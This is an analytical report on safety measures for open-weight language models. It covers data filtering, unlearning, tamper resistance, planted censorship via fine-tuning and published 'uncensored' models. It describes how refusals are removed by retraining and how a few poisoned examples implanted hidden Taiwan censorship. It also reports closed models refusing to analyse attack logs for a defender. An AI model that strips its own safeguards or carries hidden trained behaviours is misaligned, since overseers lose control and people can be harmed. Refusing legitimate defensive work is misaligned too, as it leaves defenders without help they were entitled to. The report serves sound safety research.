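Anyone choosing such a version should ask which subjects its maker trained it to refuse and look for a separate score for each, because an average can hide large differences. Before China Unicom's safety training, the 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 refused 62.9% of the risky questions in one test. Zhang, Lei and colleagues report that it refused 88.7% of the questions on "violation of values" but only 27.9% of those on discrimination.

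It also matters who ran the tests. The figures for DeepSeek-R1-Safe and MAI-DS-R1 come from their makers, Huawei and Microsoft. Outsiders have tested Perplexity's R1 1776, including Naseh and colleagues and Microsoft, which was releasing a rival version. Their results did not always match Perplexity's. Microsoft found the drop in Chinese mathematics shown above, while Perplexity had reported no loss of reasoning.

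A model can score well on reasoning tests and still have hidden restrictions. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 stock replies about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests stayed close to those of a model trained without the 30 replies. The censorship also spread to other Chinese topics.

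A tester can check a modified version in practice by writing about fifty questions from their own field, in the languages its users will use, and comparing its answers with the original model's. The questions should include plainly dangerous requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and political questions, with each category scored separately. The tester should also find out whether the maker's scores were measured on the weights alone or on a service with filters. MAI-DS-R1, for example, ran behind content filters by default on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

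### MAI-DS-R1 after its release

Microsoft's version was easy to obtain at first. Azure hosted it, GitHub (2025) let developers try it for free, and Microsoft published the weights on Hugging Face. By October 2025 no commercial provider connected to Hugging Face was running it, and no provider has served it through OpenRouter since 12 December 2025. Microsoft retired it from Azure on 27 February 2026, about ten months after release.

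The suggested replacement for the safer version was "Any DeepSeek model available in the Model catalog". Customers who followed that advice went back to DeepSeek's choices about how to handle politics and harm. The original R1 outlasted the safer version on the same platform, where Microsoft still listed it in June 2026 with a retirement date of 13 August.

People who kept the weights of MAI-DS-R1 can keep using them. But a research group that ran its study through Azure would need sixteen H200 GPUs to repeat it with the 16-bit version, or would have to use a compressed copy.

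## Removing hazardous knowledge and skills

DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid questions about Taiwan, but Naseh and colleagues still got informed answers on Chinese politics from the same weights. The training had changed the model's responses without removing its knowledge. Safety fine-tuning has the same weakness, because a model that refuses to explain something dangerous may still contain the information, which a jailbreak or some retraining can extract.

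A model that never learned a piece of hazardous information can only guess at it, even if someone gets past the model's refusals. This makes withholding such information from the model an attractive safeguard for open-weight models. But a language model that lacks a fact often writes a fluent wrong answer where another model would have declined, which is a drawback for ordinary users. An institution may therefore want its model to refuse as well.

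### Who can remove what

Keeping knowledge out of a model requires control of its training. A common estimate of the computation that training takes is

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

Training R1's base model, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens needs about 2.3 × 10²², or 144 times fewer. A research group with time on a national supercomputer can do the smaller training run, but very few universities could do the larger one, even if DeepSeek gave them the data.

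| Method | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the original training data | The data, and enough computing power to train from scratch | The first developer, or an institution that trains its own model |
| Filtering the data for a later round of training | Control of that round | Anyone who trains a finished model further |
| Unlearning | The finished weights, and examples of what to remove | Any adapting institution |

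An institution that trains a downloaded model on a large collection of code may unintentionally teach it to attack software. Choosing the code carefully can reduce that risk, but it can't remove what the model had already learned.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of data filtering. Researchers from the University of Oxford, AISI and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, tested whether a model that had never read about a hazardous subject would stay ignorant when someone tried to teach it.

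They tested this with "proxy" knowledge, biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Using a proxy let them publish the models, though they withheld the text the filter removed.

Their filter had two stages, the first of which searched for keywords. The team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract telling terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the proxy subjects, and software then searched every training document for them. A document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks. This cleared about 92% of the documents with little computation, since matching words doesn't require a GPU.

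Filtering by keywords alone would also remove useful documents, such as a hospital's hygiene advice that mentions pathogens several times. The second stage therefore passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model called ModernBERT that the team had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples. The classifier estimated how likely each document was to contain proxy knowledge and rejected those above a threshold.

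The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs. The team estimated that the classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, so filtering adds little computation for a developer that is going to train a model anyway.

The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general text followed by 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The baseline model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the later material. The "weak filter" model was trained on the same filtered general text, but the classifier reviewed its later material and removed only 4.96%.

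The difference between the last two figures shows how imprecise a keyword list is. The classifier cleared nearly half of the later documents that the keywords had flagged. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they warn that losing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

### What the filtered models knew

The team measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that biology experts wrote for this purpose. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. But someone who knows no biology and always picks the longest option scores 46%. The team stopped training its models once they passed 50%, a score that could come almost entirely from test-taking tricks.

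They therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. For the second, they showed the model each question without the options and measured how likely it found each answer, adjusting for length. This "cloze" version has 1,076 questions, and a model can't do well on it by comparing the options.

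The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze version. They scored below the baseline on the multiple-choice version but still showed some ability. The cloze result is better evidence of the models' knowledge, because the remaining multiple-choice score may reflect test-taking skill.

Filtering did no measurable harm outside biology. The team used three tests of common sense and reading comprehension, along with 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, leaving out the four closest to the filtered material. They tested ordinary school and college biology separately, because few people would want a model that was useless to biology students. The effects on general ability were small across these tests. A specialist in infectious disease would notice the filter much sooner, because their daily work relies on the missing knowledge.

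### Circuit breaking, an unlearning method

An institution that starts from finished weights might try *circuit breaking*, which trains low-rank adapters (small add-on tables of weights) at several depths in the network. O'Brien and colleagues used it for comparison because earlier tests had ranked it among the most durable methods.

At each depth, the model represents the text it is reading as a long list of numbers. Let *h* be the list that the original model produces and *h′* the list that the adapted model produces. Circuit breaking tries to make these differ as much as possible on hazardous text and as little as possible on ordinary text. A simple version of the quantity it reduces is

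loss = a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) on hazardous text + b × ‖h − h′‖ on ordinary text,

where *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) have the same length but a cosine of 0, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. If training succeeds, hazardous text produces internal activity that the later parts of the network can't use, and ordinary text produces nearly the same activity as before.

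In ordinary use, circuit breaking works about as well as filtering. The circuit-broken models did slightly better than the filtered ones on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the cloze test, and they also kept their general abilities. An institution that ran only these tests would have no reason to prefer either method.

The differences appeared when the team trained the models further, first on encyclopedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The filtered models' proxy scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A law faculty that received a circuit-broken model and fine-tuned it on court judgments could therefore restore the hazardous knowledge without meaning to or noticing.

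Unlearning is probably easier to undo than filtering because it changes so little of the model. The adapters leave the original weights in place and add a correction, so the knowledge is still there and later training only has to disrupt the correction. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves. Filtering keeps the model from learning the knowledge in the first place, so there is none for later training to uncover.

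More aggressive unlearning has its own drawbacks. The team decided against testing one well-known method, TAR, because it needs a lot of compute and careful tuning, and because other researchers had found that it damaged unrelated abilities and made models write badly.

### Resistance to deliberate retraining

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, and the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of proxy text. Earlier safeguards added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen, so the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long.

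In the filtered models' one weak result, scores on the multiple-choice test rose by a surprising amount when the team altered the models' internal activity as they ran. The same attack failed on the cloze version, so the team suspects that it improved the models' guessing rather than uncovering knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues argue both sides of how much protection 10,000 steps provides. The number is small in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps already has the machines and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost, and 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. But the person also needs good text to train on. Making the WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. Nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such text relates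 to what a model learns from it.

Filtering therefore changes what a determined misuser has to do. To restore missing knowledge, they must first find it, whereas removing refusals takes only some examples of compliance, which are easy to write. Someone who can find the knowledge may also have less need of the model.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if that information is in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models had not learned the facts in training, but they answered well when they had the abstract.

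This matters more for agents than for simple chatbots, because an agent can search the web and add what it finds to its own prompt. The team argues in partial defence that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model. That argument is fair for a single fact in one abstract, but weaker for a capable model that collects and combines many documents faster than the person could.

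Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking failed to answer biology questions even with the answer in the prompt, and they resisted several other attacks better than models with either safeguard alone. But every combination of safeguards failed when the team both retrained a model and put the answer in its prompt.

The same weakness can be useful to a host. The team suggests that a provider could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a library of sensitive documents only for trusted users. A university could give its virologists such a library behind their own login while other users get the model without it. This restriction works only on a hosted endpoint, since people who download the weights can connect the model to any library.

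### Harmful behaviour is harder to filter out

Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data and then gave the models ordinary safety training. Both groups found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these filtered models and found that they were not consistently more resistant to retraining either.

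One proposed explanation fits both sets of results. A precise scientific fact appears in only a small share of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all its sources. Insulting someone or trying to comply with a harmful request requires no special knowledge, and a model can learn these behaviours from almost any large body of text. It may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This is still a hypothesis, but it suggests that an institution worried about abusive or reckless answers should rely on safety fine-tuning.

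Teaching false facts didn't work as a substitute for removing true ones. The team had Claude rewrite the proxy documents with errors, subtly in one version and drastically in another, and added these versions to the last stage of training. The models became slightly slower to learn the real material, but their proxy scores often went up. The team suspects that text about biology, even when wrong, helped the models make better guesses.

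All of these results come from small, text-only models that had not been trained as chatbots and answered short questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters. A model that size might infer some of the missing facts from related ones that the filter left in, which the 6.9-billion-parameter models were probably too weak to do.

### Research models of biology

Developers have also filtered the training data of models that work with biological sequences instead of text. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, published the protein model ESM3-open in 2024 and left viral sequences and certain controlled toxins out of its training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the DNA model Evo 2 in 2025. It excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants.

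These exclusions are easier to define than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Sequence databases label each entry by source organism, so a developer can remove a whole taxonomic group without judging the content of each entry. Evo 2's developers found that the model did poorly on the excluded viruses, as they had intended.

Later studies partly recovered the missing abilities by changing the published weights, but the recovery was weak. One test measured how well a changed version of Evo 2 could tell more worrying virus variants from less worrying ones. Given one variant of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is far too unreliable to replace laboratory work, but it shows that leaving data out of training doesn't guarantee that a model will stay unable to do these tasks. A model that has learned the general patterns of genes and proteins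 from other organisms already has much of what it would need to learn about viruses.

The exclusions also affect people with good reasons to study viruses, such as vaccine researchers, who have to use other tools for that work.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In late 2026 two large Chinese developers applied the idea to hacking. While training Kimi K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI found that the model was steadily getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which the company had not intended to teach it. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for an intermediate round of training and to security tasks among the many tasks used for reinforcement learning.

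Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general programming tasks. The company said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

Moonshot then published a comparison with a version trained without the cuts, which developers rarely do. In its in-house test, the model gets a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, the source code and a short hint, and must take control of the program in a controlled environment. A task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other models on the same test.

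| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The data removal had a small effect. Without it, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model is still almost two and a half times as successful as its predecessor. In a commentary on the launch, Andreas Maier welcomed the comparison as rare but called the effect more modest than the company's framing suggests.

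Counting the best of three attempts may hide part of the effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate of a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, a somewhat larger drop. This is only a rough estimate because real tasks vary in difficulty, but 43% is still well above the rate of about 13% for K3.

Outsiders can test the released model, but they cannot repeat the comparison without the version that kept the security data. In AISI's tests, the released model matched a closed model from June 2026, though neither completed the hardest simulated network. AISI describes it as the first open-weight model to reach that level. The result is consistent with Moonshot's narrower claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer can meet that standard and still publish a more dangerous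 model every year, because closed models keep improving.

Another limit is that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, whose weights are also open, was already better at exploiting flaws than the released K3.1 Pro, by Moonshot's own count. Someone looking for the best downloadable model for hacking could use DeepSeek's model instead. Removing the data from K3.1 Pro would reduce the risk more if the other leading open-weight developers did the same.

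### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging service WeChat, made a similar choice. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company limited the security training of its Hy4 model to "defensive" content. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters story, adds that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into other people's systems and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Tencent kept tasks that involved finding software flaws and helping to fix them.

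Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November and said that the weights and safety documents would follow. The company published the weights with a safety evaluation card on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Hy4 has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token.

Tencent's security staff tested Hy4 and found no sign that it increased the risk of people breaking into software or getting around protections. They also concluded that it couldn't make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. In both cases, Tencent was assessing its own product. Its announcement includes no comparison like Moonshot's between versions with and without the excluded data, so outsiders can't tell whether Hy4 is poor at attacking software because of the exclusions or for other reasons. If independent testers found that it was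 good at attacking software, that would suggest it had learned the skill from ordinary programming data, as happened at Moonshot.

Tencent also published resources for fine-tuning Hy4. Most people will use these to adapt the model to office work or finance, but they can also train it on security material. *Deep Ignorance* gives some reason to hope that a model relearns missing knowledge slowly. But it tested biology facts, and a model that already programs well may need much less training to learn to attack software.

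### Can a model defend without being able to attack?

Tencent's approach assumes that developers can separate the two skills, which is partly true. A programmer does not need to know how intruders hide on a network for months or disguise malicious files in order to repair a faulty line of code, so a developer can leave such material out with little harm to a model's ability to repair code.

Offensive and defensive skills overlap heavily, which makes it hard to remove only the offensive ones. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, and Tencent kept that skill in Hy4's training. But defenders also write exploits, for example to learn which of hundreds of reported flaws are dangerous, and this is most of what penetration testers do. By leaving penetration testers' work out of the training, Tencent removed a defensive skill along with an offensive one.

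Moonshot's results support the doubters. The company removed the security material it had identified and kept general programming material, but the model retained most of its ability to write exploits. This is probably because exploit writing consists largely of reading code closely, reasoning about what a program will do and trying again after a failure, all of which ordinary programming tasks teach. Some of the skill may also have come from K3, since the cuts didn't affect its original training data. A filter that removed this ability entirely would probably have to remove much of what makes the model good at programming.

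This also helps explain why filtering had a much larger effect in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* removed particular facts and tested for those same facts, whereas Moonshot tried to suppress a skill that its model could assemble from many harmless parts.

General programming ability remained strong. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But neither Moonshot's announcement nor Tencent's shows how much defensive skill the models lost. To find out, a developer could give versions with and without the security data the same faulty programs, then measure separately how many flaws each version finds, repairs correctly and exploits. If exploitation fell by 30 points and repair by only two, the developer would have reduced offensive skill while largely preserving defensive skill,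 whereas equal falls in all three would mean the model had simply become weaker.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects attack and defence to be harder to tell apart in biology than in computer security. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish summary of reporting by the *South China Morning Post* and others, reports his view. The exclusions in ESM3-open and Evo 2 fit it. Their developers left out whole groups of viruses without trying to keep the helpful parts of virology.

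Yao nevertheless favours a mix of open and closed models, partly because more people can then use the technology for defence. Yao cites an attack on Hugging Face, the download site. Closed American models, including Claude, refused to analyse the intruders' commands because of their safeguards, so the site used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to interpret its logs. Moonshot similarly argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review.

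The models failed Hugging Face in that case because they refused, and it isn't clear that a model with filtered training data would have done the same. It would probably have tried to read the logs but might not have recognised the techniques in them. A security team could partly compensate by describing known attacks in the prompt, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use information in the prompt that they hadn't learned in training. This would help least against new kinds of attack, which nobody has described yet.

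## What safety changes do against determined misuse

A determined misuser, who will spend time, money and skill to get past a safeguard, has two ways around a redistributed version that refuses harmful requests. If they can download the version, they can undo the change by *tampering*, which means altering a model's weights or internal activity to weaken its safeguards. They can also download the original model instead.

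Better training might make a university's version of a model harder to tamper with, but no change to that version restricts access to the original. If a university published a version of R1 that nobody could tamper with, people could still download DeepSeek's version.

### The original stays available

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned all users to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025 that has had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If a developer takes down its own page, the model becomes harder to find, but the copies people already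 have are unaffected.

A misuser may only need to download the original R1, which complied with all 50 harmful prompts in one early test. If an original model refuses more often, the misuser may also have to tamper with it.

Someone can also use the original model to prepare an attack on a hosted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A university's hosted version of R1 is very similar to the original, so someone could look for jailbreaks on a private copy of R1, where nobody keeps logs, and try only the successful ones on the university's service. The university's safety training and filters would defeat some of these, but its staff would see a handful of attempts instead of hundreds.

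### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained five of them, all variants of one Llama model, to resist tampering.

The team used nine kinds of tampering. Two imitated a user who trains a model for a harmless purpose, and the other seven imitated someone who wants harmful answers. The team ran 40 trials with different settings for each kind of tampering on each model, 7,560 in all. Many earlier tests of tamper resistance used fewer settings, so a safeguard could pass because the tester had chosen poor settings, whereas a real misuser would try again after a failed attempt.

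Tampering can also ruin a model. When the team pushed one eight-billion-parameter model as far towards compliance as it would go, its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to help but has little help to give. The team therefore counted a trial only if the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10% of its starting value. If *A* is the score before tampering and *A′* the score afterwards, then

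worst-case score = highest StrongREJECT score among trials with A′ ≥ 0.9 × A.

A model that started at 45% had to keep at least 40.5% for a trial to count.

The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters. An answer that the grader rates 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness scores 0.75, so these models gave detailed answers to nearly everything.

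Luck explains little of the worst-case score, even though taking the highest of several hundred scores favours lucky results. When the team took the highest score for each kind of malicious tampering separately and averaged them, the ordinary models of this size still scored between 0.82 and 0.85, so a misuser would not have to find the one kind that works. However, the worst-case score does not show how much the tampering added, since one Mistral model already scored 0.64 before any tampering.

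The five variants built to resist tampering did little better. The undefended Llama model had a worst-case score of 0.88. The most resistant variant reduced this by only 0.12, and few researchers would accept its loss of capability for that much protection. Its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

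Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published hardening methods to three models. None of the 21 resulting models withstood the full range of tampering while keeping its abilities. Against a deliberately weakened form of tampering, one carefully adjusted method cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength tampering, no version of that method kept the score below 0.82. Hardening may therefore prevent accidents and stop someone who makes little effort, but it doesn't stop someone who persists.

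Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining on enough data will remain able to undo any safeguard in downloadable weights. They argue that developers can therefore only try to make harmful retraining "sufficiently onerous".

### What TamperBench did not test

The University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, is somewhat misleading about which models the team tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, has 350 times as many parameters as the largest of the 21 models. The team also ran smaller sets of trials on two bigger models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, so there is no sign that size protects a model. But the team did not tamper with any model as large as the full R1.

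TamperBench's most important omission is models that lack the hazardous knowledge. Every hardened model it tested had been trained to keep refusing, and removing a refusal is useful only if the model knows the answer. The models in *Deep Ignorance* rely instead on filtering hazardous material out of the training data, and TamperBench's results are no evidence against that safeguard.

The scoring has a related weakness, because StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is specific and convincing but not whether it is correct. A very small model could give confident, detailed and useless instructions for making a poison and still get a high score. TamperBench shows that refusals are easy to remove, but to learn how dangerous the resulting model is, researchers also have to test whether its harmful answers are correct.

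### Why the gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two measurements. They estimated a model's *effective dangerous capability* as

accuracy on hazardous subjects × share of harmful requests it complies with,

and defined the *safety gap* as this figure for the model without its safeguards minus the figure for the model as released. They measured accuracy with WMDP, the multiple-choice test that *Deep Ignorance* also used. To measure compliance they wrote 1,111 requests for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They tested Llama 3 models with between one and 405 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion.

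Most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests as released, and with up to 95% after the team removed their safeguards. Removing the safeguards barely changed their accuracy on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If those two models both complied with 95% of requests, their effective dangerous capability (compliance multiplied by accuracy) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. As released, nearly all the models scored below 0.05, whatever their size.

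The real difference between small and large models is probably bigger than it appears from these scores. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. The smallest model scored only nine points above that, and the largest 39 points above.

An institution that tests only the version it releases will miss this difference. A good refusal score is a weaker guide to the harm a model could do when the model is larger. Suppose an institution fine-tunes a small model and a large one, and both get a StrongREJECT score of 0.00. Someone who tampers with the large model will still get far more useful help than someone who tampers with the small one.

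The evidence comes from two model families, whose developers had given them fairly simple safety training. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate, because the accuracy questions are harmless and a model may know less about dangerous subjects. If so, the gap would be smaller than estimated.

Loss of quality does not reliably deter people from removing a model's safeguards. One kind of removal made the models' answers to ordinary questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage to larger models, but another kind left the quality almost unchanged.

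### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A developer can find out what a tampered model is capable of by tampering with it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could not train a similar model from scratch but could train the released one much further. The team removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

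OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company wanted to know whether an adversary could bring the model up to "High" capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. "High" is OpenAI's own threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats.

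Removing the refusals was easy, and the altered model refused almost no unsafe requests while keeping its general abilities. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below the High threshold. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a May 2025 DeepSeek R1 model with web search.

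The extra training, however, made little difference on the hacking tests. The original gpt-oss had never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove. The altered model still did worse than o3, and neither solved any of five simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold even after tampering and might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and it published the weights. OpenAI wanted to release the model, but the study's comparison with rival open-weight models worked against that interest. The team tampered only with gpt-oss, which made it look more dangerous relative to the others than it was. The greater risk is that the team underestimated what an adversary could achieve in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and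 most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the real tasks.

They also found that light data filtering had done little. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but the model still did as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable closed model trained without this reduction. *Deep Ignorance* got much stronger results by removing nearly all the relevant text.

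### What has changed since August 2025

The conclusion about gpt-oss is a poor guide to the models that institutions adapt now, though it may still be right about gpt-oss itself. The biggest change is in hacking. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 completed a 32-step attack in July 2026, on a deliberately vulnerable network to which the evaluators had given it initial access. Less than a year earlier, gpt-oss had failed on all of OpenAI's simulated networks when it had no hints, even after expert training in hacking, though the results aren't directly comparable because the networks were different. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, so a misuser would have had little reason to tamper with the model.

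Closed models were already ahead in biology when OpenAI published its study. OpenAI had started treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's admission that in February 2026 it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched the overall score of Claude Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model. That is reason enough not to assume that today's best open-weight models are as limited as gpt-oss was, although an overall score is not a biology test.

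An institution that adapts one of these models therefore can't rely on OpenAI's reassuring result. It needs a similar test of its own model, or of the original if the developer hasn't published such a test.

### Altered models already in public repositories

Many misusers don't need to tamper with a model themselves, because other people have already done it and published the modified models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted Hugging Face repositories that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026 and were associated with removing safeguards.

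| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Altered models merged with others | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

People published about 89 new altered models a month until November 2025, when a free tool automated much of the work. After that, they published about 338 a month.

Each altered model has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, usually published by someone other than the person who altered it. If Hugging Face takes down the altered model, the copies remain, and some are on other sites. One account that had published 936 of the copies, more than a tenth of the total, disappeared from Hugging Face after the count. The other 7,228 copies did not depend on that account.

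An earlier count, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), found 8,608 repositories by September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. One popular unaltered Qwen model alone had 38.4 million. Downloads don't measure how many people use altered models, since one person may download the same file repeatedly. The two counts can't be used to measure growth either, because their methods differed. The earlier one selected repositories by keywords, including "roleplay", and probably included some models with intact safeguards, while 10a Labs had a language model check each candidate and discarded more than 5,000.

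In the earlier study's tests, twenty altered models complied with an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for five unaltered models. The altered models still did not comply with about a quarter of the requests, so their makers' descriptions are not always accurate.

Not everyone who makes or uses an altered model wants to cause harm. Wallace and colleagues list Perplexity's R1 1776 among the "uncensored" models, although Perplexity's aim was to remove political restrictions. 10a Labs found 1,643 published applications that use or recommend altered models and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve harmless or harmful purposes. But the reason someone made an altered model matters little to an institution adapting its own version, because anyone whom that version refuses can download an altered model instead.

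### How much misuse a safer version prevents

A short calculation shows how much depends on what people do after a refusal. For a given group of misusers,

misuse prevented = a × b × c,

where *a* is the share of their attempts made through the safer version, *b* is the share of those attempts that it stops, and *c* is the share of the people stopped who do not go elsewhere. Each share is a fraction of the one before, so multiplying them gives the share of all the group's attempts that the safer version prevents. (This assumes that each person makes the same number of attempts.)

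The numbers in this table are invented:

| Group and situation | a | b | c | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Determined misusers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Determined, and the version stops everything | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Determined, and alternatives are harder to get | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Determined, and few bother with the safer version | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

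The same safeguard prevents 36% of casual misuse but only 2% of determined misuse, entirely because 90% of casual misusers give up and only 5% of determined ones do. Tampering lowers *b*, and the availability of the original model lowers *c*. Even a safeguard that nobody could undo would raise the share of determined misuse prevented from 2% to only 2.5%. Making the alternatives harder to get would raise it to 8%, but an institution that adapts a model has almost no power to do that.

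Research on tamper resistance is therefore much more useful to a model's original developer than to an institution that adapts the model later. If Moonshot released only a hardened version of a Kimi model, misusers would have no easier version of that model to use. A university that hardens the model after Moonshot has published it can't prevent misusers from using the original.

The calculation also shows how an institution could mislead itself by counting attempts. Suppose that 95 of every 100 attempts come from casual misusers and five from determined ones. The safer version prevents about 34 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But if the five determined attempts would cause 80% of the harm, the share of harm prevented is

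0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.088,

or about 9%.

Nobody has measured these shares for a real redistributed version. The third share would be the hardest to measure, because a host can see that someone stopped asking but can't see what they did next.

### Does added cost deter people?

The most common defence of safer versions is that even small obstacles deter some people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports this argument. It says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are still a concern.

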